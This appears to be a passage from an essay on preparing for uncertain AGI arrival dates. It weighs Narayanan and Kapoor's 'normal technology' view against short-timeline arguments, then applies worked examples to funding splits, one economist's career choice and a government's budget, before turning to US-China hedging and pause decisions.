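The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would prepare mainly by making society resilient. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that even very capable AI will take decades to change the economy, because people have to develop applications and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign whole buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy.

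They recommend measures they think would help whatever happens with AI, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, requirements to report accidents, and help for people who defend computer networks. They are wary of keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because a mistake by one of a few companies would then affect everybody.

The record so far supports half of this view. Economic effects have been as slow as they expected, but AI's abilities have improved much faster than most forecasters thought they would. Slow adoption would not offer much protection against AI that speeds up research inside the company that built it, because that company would be the first to use it. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor addressed this in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed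 that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it came in the near future. They also agreed that companies should be more transparent, that governments should become better at tracking AI, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. Governments have a good reason to start with measures that both sides recommend despite disagreeing so much about dates.

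### Preparing for the earliest dates, or for all of them

Some people would concentrate on short timelines even if they consider them unlikely, because so little time remains to prepare for them. Suppose 200 specialists work on a problem today and their number grows by 20% a year. They will have done 440 years of work if AGI comes in two years, and about 11,800 if it comes in fourteen. If each doubling of the total work helps equally, one extra year of a specialist's work now is worth about 27 times as much in the first case. Even if the first case has only a 10% chance and the second has 90%, the first accounts for about three-quarters of the extra year's expected value.

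This is a serious argument, but it depends on two years being enough to do something useful. A specialist can test a model or draft an emergency law in that time, but nobody can design, manufacture and install a new kind of chip for verifying treaties. The argument also depends on the field continuing to grow by 20% a year. If everyone rushed to prepare for 2028, nobody would train the people expected to do the work in the 2030s.

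A funder can instead spread its money across dates. Suppose AGI could arrive early or late, both outcomes would be equally bad, and each doubling of the money spent preparing for either one prevents the same amount of harm. The best split then matches the probabilities. A funder with $100 million and a 40% chance of early arrival should spend $40 million preparing for that and $60 million preparing for late arrival. If other funders had already put $50 million into early arrival and nothing into late arrival, the total would be $150 million, of which $60 million should go to early arrival. The funder should then add only $10 million to that and spend the other $90 million on late arrival. A funder should therefore find out which dates others are neglecting before asking which date is most likely.

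### One person's career

Suppose a 25-year-old with an economics degree wants to work on AI policy and can either take a job at a government testing office now or spend five years on a doctorate first. The job allows 4 units of useful work a year, a doctorate raises this to 10, and the work stops mattering once AGI arrives.

| AGI arrives in | Job now | Doctorate first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12 | 0 |
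| 10 years | 40 | 50 |
| 20 years | 80 | 150 |

The doctorate is better if AGI is more than about eight years away. If three years and twenty years are equally likely, the doctorate is worth 75 on average and the job 46. The twenty-year case has more weight in these averages because a longer career contains more work. The job would be better only if work done before an early arrival were worth about six times as much as the same work before a late one. Early work could be worth that much, according to the argument from scarce time, but only if a junior official can achieve something in three years.

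The economist may not have to choose for good. If the university will hold the place for a year, taking the job first means giving up one year of a later career but gaining a year of evidence about AI and about the job. Other steps make sense whenever AGI arrives. Savings and skill at using AI tools and catching their mistakes will help next month as well as in 2040. Borrowing heavily because AGI will supposedly make debts meaningless is a bad plan if AGI arrives late, and so is spending ten years training for a single task that AI already does fairly well if AGI arrives early, unless the person would enjoy the training for its own sake.

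### One government's budget

A government can do several things at once, but it has to pay for them from the same budget. The table gives a judgement of how some proposals would fare depending on when AGI arrives.

| Proposal | AGI by 2029 | AGI around 2040 | No AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire people who can test models and investigate accidents | Useful at once | Useful | Useful, since ordinary AI also fails |
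| Make hospitals and power grids harder to hack | Useful if work starts now | Useful | Useful |
| Pay extra unemployment benefit automatically if joblessness jumps | Very useful | Useful | Cheap, and helps in any recession |
| Fund ten years of university research on AI safety | Mostly too late | Very useful | Partly useful |
| Build a public data centre to train frontier models | Possibly useful | Obsolete by then | Probably wasteful |
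| Train fewer doctors because AI will replace them | Might save money | Causes a shortage | Causes a shortage |

The first three proposals are useful whether AGI arrives early or late, so they should come first. The unemployment benefit is structured like an if-then commitment, so legislators who disagree about AGI could all vote for it. The university research fails only if AGI comes early, and the other proposals cover that case, so it is a reasonable use of part of the remaining money. Training fewer doctors would save a little money in one future and do great harm in the others, so the government should wait until AI is doing doctors' work before cutting training.

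Countries can make the same mistakes. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* warns that the American economy is increasingly built for one path, which depends on advanced chips, huge data centres and models that keep improving as they grow. Excluding data-centre equipment and software, American GDP grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. China's investments in practical uses of AI should pay off sooner if AGI is late. But focusing on practical uses does not protect a country from bad investments. Chinese subsidies have encouraged so much competition that electric-car profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. China's approach would also leave it behind if a superhuman AI researcher appeared in America next year.

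For a few decisions, no option does well at every possible arrival date. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models because they spread the means of defence, but acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control if one arrived. Whether to pause is another such decision. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow down substantially now, because they expect AI to take over its own research in 2027, while Erdil told Patel that it was too early for a pause. A government could prepare for a pause without ordering one, by deciding who would have the authority and how inspectors would check compliance. But it would eventually have to allow or forbid a particular training run, and its decision would depend on how likely it thought the early dates were.
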